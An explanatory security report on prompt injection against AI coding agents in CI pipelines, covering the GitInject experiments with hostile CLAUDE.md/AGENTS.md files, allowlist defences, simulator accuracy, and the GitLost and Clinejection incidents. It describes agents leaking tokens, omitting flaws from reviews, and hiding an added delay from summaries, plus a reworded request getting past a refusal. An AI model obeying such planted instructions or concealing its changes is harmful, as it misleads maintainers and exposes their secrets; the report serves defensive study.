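The comparison favours TaintAWI. The list of confirmed cases came from its own reports, so it was certain to find them all. The other tools scored zero only because they stop tracing data at the prompt, and the researchers chose not to give ARGUS and CodeQL rules for following a model's output. On prompt-to-agent cases, which all five tools can detect, the best of the other tools found about three-quarters as many as TaintAWI.

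To look for cases that TaintAWI had missed, the researchers reviewed 400 alerts that only the other four scanners had raised, 100 from each, and found 13 real ones. Those scanners raised several thousand such alerts in total, so TaintAWI could have missed considerably more cases. The survey may also undercount agents that fetch an issue by its number.

### How far to trust the count

Wang and colleagues called a workflow "exploitable" if they reviewed it and concluded that an outsider with the powers they assumed could exploit it. Their review could not establish that a particular model would obey a particular text. They acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow fails when it runs.

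The severity of the cases varies widely. In 391 of them, the attacker could influence a change on GitHub, which could be anything from adding a label to editing a pull request. The shell or tool execution category covers 307 cases, but it doesn't separate workflows where a stranger could run any command from those where a fixed command receives a tainted argument.

Many of the affected projects are also tiny or inactive. Of the 343 new cases, 156 were in repositories with no stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and no successful workflow runs. The researchers gave priority to disclosing the other 187. They formally reported 85 of these, since the remaining 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting a flaw. By publication, maintainers had responded to 26 cases. They had accepted or fixed 24, and OpenAI and Google had acknowledged the other two. These responses support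 the researchers' judgement in those cases, but most of the 496 have not been confirmed by the people who run the projects.

The count also depends heavily on the AI Inference action, which accounts for 79.2% of the cases. The action used GitHub Models, a service that gave access to models from many providers. The developer Simon Willison (2026) says the service's biggest benefit was letting code in GitHub Actions use the GitHub credential already present there instead of a separate key. GitHub (2026) retired the service for all customers on 30 July, and Willison found out when one of his workflows failed.

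Workflows that still depend on GitHub Models can no longer get a response from it, so many of the 393 AI Inference cases have probably stopped being exploitable since May without being fixed. The flaw returns if a maintainer connects the same workflow to another model and leaves the later steps unchanged. Use of other actions may also have grown. In September, Isbarov and colleagues' search found nearly six times as many workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action as this survey included, though the two searches used different methods.

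### Typed outputs and allowlists

Wang and colleagues advise developers to validate a model's output before a later step uses it. A typed output has a fixed form, such as a list of strings or a choice among named options. An allowlist is stricter and lists every value the next step will accept.

OpenAI's labelling workflow has the first of these protections. It requires an object that contains only a list of strings, and the second job checks for the list again before using it. This stops Codex from returning free-form text or adding unexpected fields. But the labels can be any strings, so if a hostile issue led Codex to return `bug` and `approved-for-release`, the second job would try to apply both. If the job also compared each label with the 24 in the prompt, it would apply `bug` and discard `approved-for-release`.

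Ordinary code has to compare the label Codex returns with the list of allowed labels. OpenAI's prompt already tells Codex which labels to choose from, but hostile text in the same prompt could lead it to ignore that instruction. The `safe-outputs` list in GitHub Agentic Workflows is a related check on the kinds of change an agent requests.

An allowlist also has to cover which issue is changed. Google's example workflow validated the labels but let the model choose which issue received them. The simplest solution is to take the issue number from the triggering event, as OpenAI's workflow does. A scheduled job that handles many issues at once has no single triggering issue, so it should check that each issue number in the model's answer was in the batch it sent.

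Free text is harder to constrain because a summary or code review has no finite list of acceptable values. A workflow can limit its length, remove links and keep the shell from executing it, but it can't verify that the text is true. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes containing such text with two models. One reads the untrusted material and has no tools. The other has tools but never sees the material, and it handles the first model's result only by reference, without reading it. Hostile text then has no direct way to influence which tools the second model uses. It can still alter that result, and the paper acknowledges that an injection in someone's calendar could change the content of an email the system sends.

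Even a strict allowlist can't stop a wrong value that is on the list. A stranger's text might lead the model to label a serious security flaw `documentation`. The label is permitted and the issue number is correct, so every check passes. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests a similar restriction on models that read security logs. The models can output only a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, and one of three prewritten recommendations. This prevents them from leaking secrets in free text, but an attacker could still get the verdict "benign". The paper treats the restriction as a baseline, not a complete defence.

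Wu, Chang and Yan (2026), in *Poisoned into Action*, measured how often the model jev-1.13.0 makes a wrong but permitted choice. They gave it twenty invented tasks and had it pick one of three actions in each, such as closing a security incident, queueing it for investigation or escalating it. A program then carried out the choice without checking whether it was correct.

When the researchers added an untrusted note that misstated what a marker in the data meant, the program carried out a wrong action in 10 of 60 trials. When the note instead ordered the model to choose the wrong action, the program carried out none in 60 trials. The study is small and covers a single model, and the researchers call the findings exploratory. But if the pattern holds for issue triage, an attacker may do better by lying about a bug than by giving the model orders, and a false bug report contains no instruction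 for a filter to detect.

Wu and colleagues also tried to catch wrong choices by running each decision again without the documents from untrusted sources and allowing the action only if the answer stayed the same. In the condition where they tested it, this check blocked the one wrong action. It also withheld 10 correct actions in the attacked trials and 16 in the 60 trials with no attack. The researchers traced 12 of those 16 to the check mishandling cases with no untrusted document, and fixing this left four. An issue tracker can't easily use the same method, because the model has to judge the stranger's report and would have nothing to label without it.

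A maintainer can control how much harm a wrong label does. A mistaken `bug` label takes a moment to correct. But if the allowlist also includes `ready-to-merge`, and another workflow merges any pull request with that label, one wrong label from the model can merge a stranger's code into the project.

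## Instruction files that arrive with the code under review

In the attacks described so far, the hostile text reached the agent as material to work on, such as an issue to label or a pull request to summarise. A contributor can also include an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, in the pull request. If the harness loads that file, the model reviews the code under the contributor's own instructions.

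Isbarov and colleagues call this config-file injection. In an automated review it takes four steps.

1. An outsider opens a pull request that contains some code and a new or altered instruction file. No maintainer has accepted either.
2. The event starts a run, and the checkout action copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner so that the agent can examine it. The outsider's instruction file comes with the code.
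3. The harness starts, finds the file by its name and puts the contents into the model's input as guidance.
4. The agent begins the review and reads the pull request's description and code for the first time.

Agent harnesses load instruction files in slightly different ways. Gemini CLI treats GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and Codex searches the folder tree for AGENTS.md. Claude Code Action instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. A workflow triggered by `pull_request_target` is exposed to malicious instructions in a contributor's copy of these files only if it checks out that contributor's version.

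Attackers had previously used instruction files against coding assistants in developers' editors. In those attacks, the project had already adopted the file, for instance from a public collection of rules, and a developer was present while the assistant worked. In a fully automated pipeline, nobody has to approve the file and the agent runs unattended.

### What the harness decides and what the model decides

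Isbarov and colleagues distinguish two levels of trust. Operator-level text, such as the system prompt and the prompt in the workflow file, comes from the people running the agent. User-level text is what the agent reads during its task, such as a pull request's description. The harness places instruction files at the operator level.

A text's level depends on where it appears in the model's input and how the harness introduces it. The computer does not enforce these levels as permissions. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) notes that Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, so Claude may disregard it.

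The attack therefore depends on two separate behaviours. The harness uses file names to determine which text counts as an instruction, before the model produces any output. The model determines whether to carry out a particular request. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests in pull request descriptions does not change which files the harness loads.

Once the harness has loaded an instruction file from a fork, the model cannot tell it from one the owner wrote and can judge it only by its content. Although a request to publish a password is suspicious in any file, a request to leave some of the code out of the review looks much like the guidance that real projects write.

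Isbarov and colleagues argue that vendors cannot simply stop trusting these files, because agents need some way to learn a project's conventions and would be less useful if they ignored them. That is a good reason to trust files that maintainers have accepted, but a much weaker reason to trust a file in an unmerged pull request, because the harness could use the version on the default branch instead.

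### How GitInject runs an attack

In June 2026, Isbarov and colleagues at Virginia Tech and the AI Sequrity Company released GitInject, a program that attacks real workflows in temporary repositories. For each run, it creates a public repository, adds the workflow, some source code and any secrets, and opens a pull request or issue containing the hostile text. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. When the run finishes, GitInject records the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and account they attacked.

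The tests covered eleven named attacks on five workflows that used coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Each attack was run five times on each model chosen for it.

If a successful attack would leave a trace in the repository, such as a credential in a comment, a program checked for that trace through GitHub's interface. Hostile text cannot manipulate the result of such a check. A reviewer's failure to mention a flaw leaves no such trace, so a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compared the review with a written list of criteria. The researchers then checked each of its verdicts by hand.

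The eleven attacks formed 23 pairings with workflows, and 15 of these succeeded on at least one model. Five of ten attempts to obtain a credential succeeded, as did five of six attempts to get a flawed change past the reviewer. One of three attempts to list the owner's private repositories succeeded, on Cline's workflow, which anyone could start by mentioning the agent in a comment. The other four successes ran up the owner's bill.

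### Exposing a credential

The checkout action normally leaves the job token on the runner's disk so that later Git commands can use it. In one group of attacks, an instruction file directed the agent to find a credential on the runner and include it in the review comment, where anyone could read it. These attacks worked against the Claude, Codex and Gemini workflows, though not with every model.

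The Gemini version of the attack also exposed the project's Gemini key. The harness withholds this key from the commands the agent runs, but the agent could still recover it from the runner. Isbarov and colleagues tested the same instruction in two places, keeping the request and workflow the same. It failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when they put it in the pull request's description, but succeeded in all five runs on each when they put it in GEMINI.md.

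The Claude and Codex workflows ran on `pull_request`, so an attack from a fork would expose only a read-only job token. That token would give an attacker little on a public repository, because anyone can already read the code.

Isbarov and colleagues argue that instruction files weaken the protection that `pull_request` provides, because the contributor's written instructions steer an agent the project trusts. But an agent that needs a stored model key would normally not start on that trigger for an outsider's pull request. The attack therefore mainly threatens projects that have arranged to run a working agent on outside contributions, for example by switching to `pull_request_target`.

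### Leading a reviewer to overlook a flaw

The other group of attacks targeted the agent's judgement. The pull request added a module meant to protect a website against forged requests. The module took slightly longer to compare secret tokens the more of the token was correct, so an attacker may be able to work out the token by measuring response times. The accompanying instruction file narrowed the scope of the review to exclude this flaw.

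With the file in place, Claude's review said the token comparison was handled properly and raised only points unrelated to security. In a paired run without the file, Claude flagged the flaw. Claude could therefore find the flaw, but the instruction file led it to leave the flaw out of its review.

This attack needs no shell or credential. An agent that could only read code and write a review would still write a misleading one. The damage depends on what the maintainers do with the review. A maintainer who reads the whole change can see both the comparison and the new instruction file, but one who merges whatever the agent has passed may see neither.

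### Results by model

The table shows how many of the attempted attacks succeeded. It leaves out the attack that runs up the owner's bill, which succeeded even on some models that resisted every other attack in a pull request's description. The GPT models faced fewer attacks because OpenAI's workflow handles only pull requests.

| Model | Hostile text in a pull request or issue | Hostile text in an instruction file |
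|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every request in the text of a pull request or issue. Seven complied with both attacks that used an instruction file, and the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both.

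The columns do not cover identical sets of attacks, so the paired runs give a cleaner comparison. Isbarov and colleagues tested the seven models that had complied with an instruction file, delivering the same request through the file and through the pull request's description. This gave fourteen comparisons. In ten, the request succeeded only through the instruction file. In the other four, it succeeded both ways.

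The harness alone does not determine the outcome. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models tested, did not comply when the same harnesses loaded the same hostile files. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, complied with both attacks, so newer models are not necessarily resistant. The experiment cannot separate the effects of capability, training and the vendors' system prompts.

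### How much five runs can establish

The results on GitHub Actions were unusually uniform for language models, possibly because the attacks depended on exact wording. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each place of delivery, and ran each paraphrase once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 attempts through CLAUDE.md succeeded, and all 20 through the pull request's description failed. For this model and workflow, where the text was placed mattered far more than how it was worded.

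Five failures in a row still leave a lot of room for doubt. A standard way to estimate the range of success rates compatible with a result is the 95% Wilson interval. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the interval is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

For five runs, this gives 43.4%. An attack with a 40% success rate would fail in all five runs about 8% of the time, which is too often to rule out. By the same method, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 56.6%.

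This uncertainty matters more for the attacks that failed than for those that succeeded. A project is at risk whether an attack works every time or in only six runs out of ten. But a contributor can open more than one pull request, and an attack with a 40% chance of success would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts more than 99% of the time. Bringing the upper end of the interval down to 5% would take about 73 runs without a successful attack. The lack of successful attacks against Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 is good evidence that these models resist better than their predecessors, but it does not establish that the attacks almost never work.

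### Replications on GitLab and Hugging Face

The attack requires only that a checkout puts the contributor's file where the harness looks for it, which also happens on other platforms. Isbarov and colleagues adapted two of the Claude attacks to GitLab's pipelines and to an agent that reviews pull requests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded.

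| Attack and place of delivery | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked flaw, CLAUDE.md | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Overlooked flaw, description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exposed credential, CLAUDE.md | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credential, description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The instruction file worked every time on all three platforms. On Hugging Face, the description alone was also enough to expose the credential. The researchers suggest that this agent may not separate operator text from user text as the others do, and so may give the description as much weight as the file. They didn't examine the agent's inputs to check.

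The researchers wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, using Claude Code. The replications therefore show that the attack also works outside GitHub, but they are not evidence about the review agents that GitLab sells. The Hugging Face result may likewise be due to how the researchers connected the agent rather than to the site itself.

### Why simulated tests misjudged the attacks

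Researchers usually test prompt injection in a simulation. When the model calls a tool, the test program returns an invented result instead of running the tool. This is cheaper and safer than a live run, but the invented result has to include whatever the attack depends on.

Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten attack tasks for three such systems, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They combined the tasks with five models and two jobs for the agent, and kept the 69 combinations that they could compare with a live result in all three systems. In live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 of the 69 combinations.

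| Simulator | Missed, of 14 that worked | Wrongly predicted to work, of 55 that failed | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 (71.4%) | 8 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

The simulation missed attacks because it lacked files that are present in a live run. In a live run, the checkout action leaves a credential on disk, and an agent that obeys the hostile instruction finds it. The simulation performs no checkout, so an agent can obey the same instruction and find nothing, and the simulator then records a failed attack.

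AgentDojo's false alarms had the opposite cause. The simulation lets the agent's commands read a variable and connect to outside servers, but a real runner may hide that variable or block those connections. An attack that a live workflow would have stopped then appears to succeed in the simulation.

The agreement figures are misleading because InjecAgent and ToolEmu agree with the live runs more often than AgentDojo does, yet they detected none of the 14 attacks that succeeded. A program that predicted failure every time would get the same 79.7%, because 55 of the 69 attacks failed.

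These miss rates come from a demanding set of tasks. Six of the ten depended on things that exist only on a real runner, which the three benchmarks were not designed to imitate. Isbarov and colleagues accept that a simulator with the right files would do better, but its builder would have to know in advance which files matter. The researchers found one of their attacks on credentials only by running the real workflow after three simpler attempts had failed.

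A live run can also show that a workflow that looks vulnerable is not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an attack in which hostile text in a failed test's log would lead a repair agent to move a release label onto unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the owner's account. From an outside account, the workflow never started because it first checks information about forks that GitHub omits. The researchers dropped the attack, but a simulator that did not reproduce this omission would have reported a serious flaw.

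### Evidence on newer models

No research paper appears to have repeated GitInject's instruction-file attacks on models released since. Nakibly and Babo tested their collection of attacks on current Claude models, which obeyed none of them, but those attacks were hidden in issues and pull requests. Other experiments from 2026 are more closely related, but they don't settle whether instruction-file attacks work on newer models.

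In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted hostile instructions in a fictional software engineer's working folder and gave the agent a routine programming task. One instruction, in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, called for code that would expose a private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in eight of ten trials and GPT-5.2 in three. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never complied. The Opus 4.7 result is consistent with its record in GitInject, and the GPT-5.5 result suggests that a model newer than GPT-5.4 also resists such instructions.

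The same two models did much worse with a request that looked ordinary. Another file in the folder presented an outdated package with known security flaws as a project requirement. Opus 4.7 installed it in nine of ten trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. The harness does not load that file automatically, so the two requests differed in more than their content. Still, the result suggests that a strong model may recognise a theft but follow a harmful instruction that looks like routine project maintenance.

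An agent may also refuse a hostile instruction but leave it in place. When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 always refused to expose the key but never removed the instruction. A maintainer might merge a pull request whose instruction file the reviewing agent had ignored, and another workflow with a cheaper model could then load the file from the default branch.

Santos de Moura and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum, wrote instruction files that presented safety checks in code as bad engineering practice. They tested whether these files affected the security of programs that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two open models wrote for 36 tasks in C and C++. The share of secure programs changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each agent did each task only once per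 condition and the researchers calculate that a change of fewer than six tasks could be chance.

Claude named the instruction file in about two-thirds of its final messages. One of those messages also warned that the code it had written could fail on malformed input, so a maintainer who read it would have learned of both the file and the weakness. The open models mostly mentioned the file only in their reasoning, where some called it an attack but still produced insecure code. These results are for agents that write code, and an agent that reviews someone else's code may behave differently.

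GPT-5.4's good result in GitInject may not extend to other kinds of hostile file. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories containing various kinds of poisoned files. Among the set-ups compared, attacks succeeded most often against Codex with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 and least often against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Success rates were highest when the user had asked the agent to run the project's tests.

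*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest general attack success rates. The researchers tested attacks on the files that persistent assistants reload in every session, including AGENTS.md, across seven harnesses and four advanced models. In most combinations, more than half of the attacks succeeded. The agents worked as personal assistants with imitation applications, and the researchers had screened the attacks by running them first, so these rates aren't an estimate of how often an arbitrary hostile file would succeed in a build pipeline.

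### Which version of the file the harness loads

Vendors have moved in opposite directions on where a reviewing agent should get its instructions. In June, GitHub's Copilot code review began reading a project's AGENTS.md file (GitHub, 2026). A month later, it began taking all such instructions from the head branch, which contains the proposed change, instead of the base branch, into which the change would be merged (GitHub, 2026). This lets developers test new instructions before merging them.

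Letting a pull request supply its own review instructions is convenient when a trusted colleague wrote the change. GitHub documents this behavior for pull requests in general. If it also applies to pull requests from forks, an outsider can write the instructions Copilot uses to review the outsider's own code. GitHub cautions that Copilot may not follow every instruction, but that unreliability is no protection against a hostile file.

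Anthropic moved towards reading settings from the base branch after a flaw in Claude Code Action. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* explains that the action checked out the contributor's branch and read settings from it. One settings file lists extra tool programs the harness connects to, and the action enabled all of them without asking. A contributor could therefore run code on the runner and take the workflow's secrets. Because the harness enabled the programs, the attack would have worked even if the model had refused every hostile request.

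According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, version 1.0.74 fixed the vulnerability by restoring the affected settings from the base branch before the agent starts. The fix protects only the files on a list. A change proposed in April, *fix* (mahangu, 2026), shows a list that includes the top-level CLAUDE.md file but not those in subfolders.

This is hard to reconcile with GitInject, whose attacks through CLAUDE.md succeeded on the same action. Isbarov and colleagues may have tested a version or setup that the protection did not cover. They also caution that their results may have changed since they notified the vendors. A maintainer should therefore not assume that the current action fails in the same way, or that it is safe for every instruction file.

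Such lists also go out of date, because the vendor decides which files its harness treats as instructions. While Isbarov and colleagues were working on their study, harnesses began to accept custom commands and tools in other file formats. The researchers did not test those formats, but a defence that checks only for CLAUDE.md and similar files would miss them.

### A dependency that writes the file

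Restoring an instruction file from the base branch before the agent starts does not help if something on the machine writes a new one afterwards. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes such a case in OpenAI's Codex. NVIDIA's security testers built a small program with a dependency (an outside library it imports) and made that dependency malicious.

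A developer asked Codex to change a greeting in the program. During the build, the library ran, detected that it was in a Codex environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file containing hostile instructions. Codex read the file and followed it, adding a five-minute delay to the program. The file also contained an instruction to leave the delay out of the description of the change. Codex also added a code comment intended to keep any AI that summarised the pull request from mentioning the delay. The developer's request and the project's own files had contained no hostile text.

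According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's post, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack does not significantly increase the risk that a compromised dependency already poses. NVIDIA concedes that the attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment.

OpenAI's argument starts from a correct premise. A malicious library can alter source files directly and read any credential that the build step can read. If the agent has no further access and a person inspects every line of the resulting change, the AGENTS.md file gives the attacker little beyond what the library could already do.

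The argument is weaker when the agent can do things the library cannot. NVIDIA ran Codex without internet access, but the agent's work still left the environment as a pull request. A library confined to a build step without credentials could use an instruction file to influence an agent that holds a write token. The file also lets the attacker shape how the agent explains the change. If the library had altered the source itself, the agent might have noticed an edit it had not made and reported it.

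An instruction can also remain after the library that added it is gone. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious package altered Claude Code's stored memory on a developer's machine. The change survived a restart and affected every project on that machine, including those that had never used the package. Anthropic patched that particular vulnerability. A temporary runner would normally discard such a change at the end of the job, so the danger is greater on developers' own computers and on runners kept between jobs.

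OpenAI's reply doesn't apply to an instruction file in a fork pull request, because the attacker has not compromised anything beforehand and the project's own checkout puts the file on the runner.

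## What the agent's credentials let it reach

Once hostile text has redirected an agent, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. An agent's effective authority is everything it can read, change or spend from where it runs, including anything it can reach only by way of another system. It comes from the job token and stored secrets, and from four other sources:

- The provider key pays for the model, so a thief can run up the project's bill.
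- A shell can run any program on the runner and read most of what is stored there.
- A network connection can carry data out and bring programs in.
- Shared storage holds files that other jobs will later read and trust.

Microsoft warns that an attacker who influences an agent may be able to steer it towards sensitive files on the runner using only its file-reading tool, even if the agent has no shell.

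A maintainer can work out the effective authority in stages. Let *A*₀ be the tools, credentials and storage that the agent's own job holds, and let *R*(*A*) be everything that somebody holding *A* could obtain or alter. Then

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ ∪ *R*(*A*ₙ),

and the effective authority is the set at which this stops growing. The permissions in a workflow file describe only part of *A*₀. The authority that the task needs is usually smaller still, and the agent can do its work without the rest. An attacker can use all of it.

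### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. For example, an agent that can read a company's private repositories may read them for a stranger who asks in an issue. GitHub's access checks don't prevent this, because they examine the agent's token, which is valid.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a "lethal trifecta" that makes such an agent leak information: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. He applied it to an attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner on GitHub's MCP server, which gives a model tools for working on GitHub. That server alone let a model read its user's repositories, read strangers' issues and open pull requests. A hostile issue in a public repository led the agent to disclose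 private information about the user.

In a build pipeline, the way out can be a public comment or run log, as in Comment and Control.

Removing any one of the trifecta's three elements prevents the leak, but the trifecta doesn't cover other kinds of attack. For example, an agent that can push code could add an attacker's change to the project without reading anything private.

### What a labelling agent needs

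An agent whose only task is to label new issues has to read each issue and the list of available labels, attach one or more of those labels, and contact the model provider, but it does not need a shell.

GitHub's permissions are too coarse to limit an agent to labelling issues. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code Action cites write access to issues as an example of an extremely limited permission, suitable for labelling. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, disagrees, pointing out that the same permission lets its holder edit or delete existing issues.

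If a maintainer doesn't specify a token, the agent gets far more access. Claude Code Action then uses a token from Anthropic's Claude GitHub App, an automated account that a project installs with its own permissions. The app can write to code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files.

| Authority | What the agent can change | Worst outcome if a stranger redirects it |
|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | The labels on one new issue | A wrong label |
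| Write access to issues | Any issue in the repository | Deleted or falsified reports, including false words under a maintainer's name |
| The Claude app's default token | Code and workflow files as well | The attacker's code in the project, or a new workflow that sends out its secrets |

The first row applies only if no other workflow treats a label as permission to act. A project can come close to that row by giving the agent a read-only token and having ordinary code apply the label, as OpenAI's labelling workflow does.

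In all three cases the job usually also holds a provider key. RyotaK argues that this key alone makes the job unsuitable for processing text from strangers. By that standard, almost no project could use an agent that holds its own key to sort outsiders' issues. A project with a low spending limit on the key might reasonably accept the risk. It would have less reason to accept the access in the third row, because labelling issues never requires permission to change code.

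### GitLost: harm from read access

Levi, of Noma Security, found that an agent can leak private code even when its token is read-only. He disclosed the attack, called GitLost, on 6 July 2026. The workflow he tested ran on GitHub Agentic Workflows and started when an issue was assigned. It read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

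The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, worded as a routine follow-up from a sales executive. It included a question about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and published the contents in its reply. Levi reports that other triggering events worked as well as issue assignment.

The workflow file that Levi published declared only read permissions and allowed the agent to request only one change, a comment. But the researchers had also created and supplied a separate token, which gave the agent access to the private repository.

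That extra token was essential because, according to GitHub's documentation as of May 2026, an agent can by default read the repository it runs in and public repositories, but needs additional credentials for any other private one. GitHub's FAQ says a maintainer can provide a personal access token, which a user creates from their own account. By default, the agent can then read every repository the token covers. A maintainer can restrict the agent to the current repository by adding one line, but has to know to do so.

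GitHub's safeguards did not stop the disclosure. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the request on its own but complied after a small wording change led it to treat the request as a continuation of its existing task. Expert Insights identifies the agent as Copilot, but Levi's published settings select Claude Opus 4.6, so it is unclear which product's refusals the researchers overcame. The settings allowed the agent only to comment, but did not restrict which repositories' contents it could include in a comment.

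Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. According to Levi, no code change could fix the problem, and Noma suggested adding a note to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. Two days after the disclosure, GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* says that GitHub later updated its documentation, and that Noma believes the design flaw remains.

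Several developers who commented on the demonstration objected that the researchers had manually created a broad token and given it to an agent that answers the public, against GitHub's advice to give tokens access to as few repositories as possible. They are right that a default installation would not have leaked the file. The demonstration also used only Noma's own repositories, and the private file contained a line of test text.

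Researchers have to supply a broad token to test what happens with one, and real organisations have an incentive to do the same because a single token for all repositories is easier to manage than one for each. GitLost shows that the leak is possible, but nobody appears to have counted how many organisations connect such a token to an agent that reads public issues.

One Hacker News commenter proposed that an agent should never have permissions that the person using it lacks. This would remove the confused deputy problem, and GitLab's agents already work under a similar rule. Limiting the agent in GitLost to the issue author's rights would have protected the private file. But a strict version of the rule would stop the labelling agent from working, because an outsider who opens an issue normally has no right to label it.

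### Clinejection: from an issue to a release

The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, limited their agent's token, but the agent could still affect what they published. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) says that any GitHub user could start the agent and that it had a shell. Its token could read the code and write to issues, but could not push code. The only secret the agent could reach directly was the Anthropic key.

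The triage job also had access to a cache, which stores files such as downloaded libraries so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. On GitHub, every workflow that runs on the default branch can write to that branch's cache, even if none of its steps use one. Cline's nightly release job, which published an automatic build, restored its libraries from the same cache.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and described the full chain, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*:

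1. A hostile issue title leads the agent to run the attacker's code on the triage runner.
2. That code replaces library files in the shared cache. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite existing entries, but its rules for clearing out old ones left a way to substitute new files.
3. The nightly job restores those files as if they were its own and runs them. It holds the credentials for publishing Cline.
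4. The attacker takes the credentials and uses them to publish a release.

Willison (2026) observes that keeping the release secrets out of the triage job limited the damage a prompt injection could do directly. In the notation above, the cache belonged to *A*₀, the nightly job to *A*₁ and the publishing credentials to *A*₂.

The credentials for Cline's nightly releases could also publish a full release, even though full releases came from a separate workflow that did not use the cache. The VS Code marketplace and Open VSX, where Cline published its extension, tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for nightly and full releases.

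#### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan demonstrated only the start of this chain. He tested it on a copy of Cline's repository, with one logging setting changed and his own Anthropic key, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. He had used the cache technique in other disclosures but does not report running it against Cline.

| Link in the chain | Khan's own evidence | Evidence about the real attack |
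|---|---|---|
| Issue text makes the agent run code | Succeeded in every attempt on his copy | No direct evidence |
| Code in the triage job alters the cache | Described, not run on Cline | Nightly runs failed from 31 January to 3 February with signs of tampering |
| The nightly job exposes its credentials | Inferred from the workflow files | An anonymous sender claimed on 10 February to hold working credentials |
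| Someone publishes a release | Not attempted | An unauthorised npm release on 17 February |

Khan had reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It then began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page that Cline used to check its work listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Khan passed on the anonymous claim, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

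Eight days after the workflows were removed, someone used the old token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. It was available for about eight hours. The release did not affect Cline's editor extensions, which account for most of the millions of installations that Khan feared an attacker could reach.

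The timing and the signs of tampering make prompt injection through the triage workflow, the route Khan described, the most likely explanation for the token theft, but they do not prove it. Khan calls the workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used it, without producing a record that connects the stolen token to a particular issue. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. The Hacker News (2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence when it says that the real attack happened exactly as Khan had described.

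Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. The second change would have stopped the attack even if a stranger still controlled the triage agent. Cline has also replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived proof that a release came from a particular workflow run, so there is no longer a permanent token to steal. This proof is also a risk if a job running an agent can request it.

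### A read-only job that could obtain write access

Claude Code Action uses a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the job's workflow and repository. A job can request this statement if it has the `id-token: write` permission. Anthropic's server checks the statement and returns a token for the Claude GitHub App, which can write to code and workflow files.

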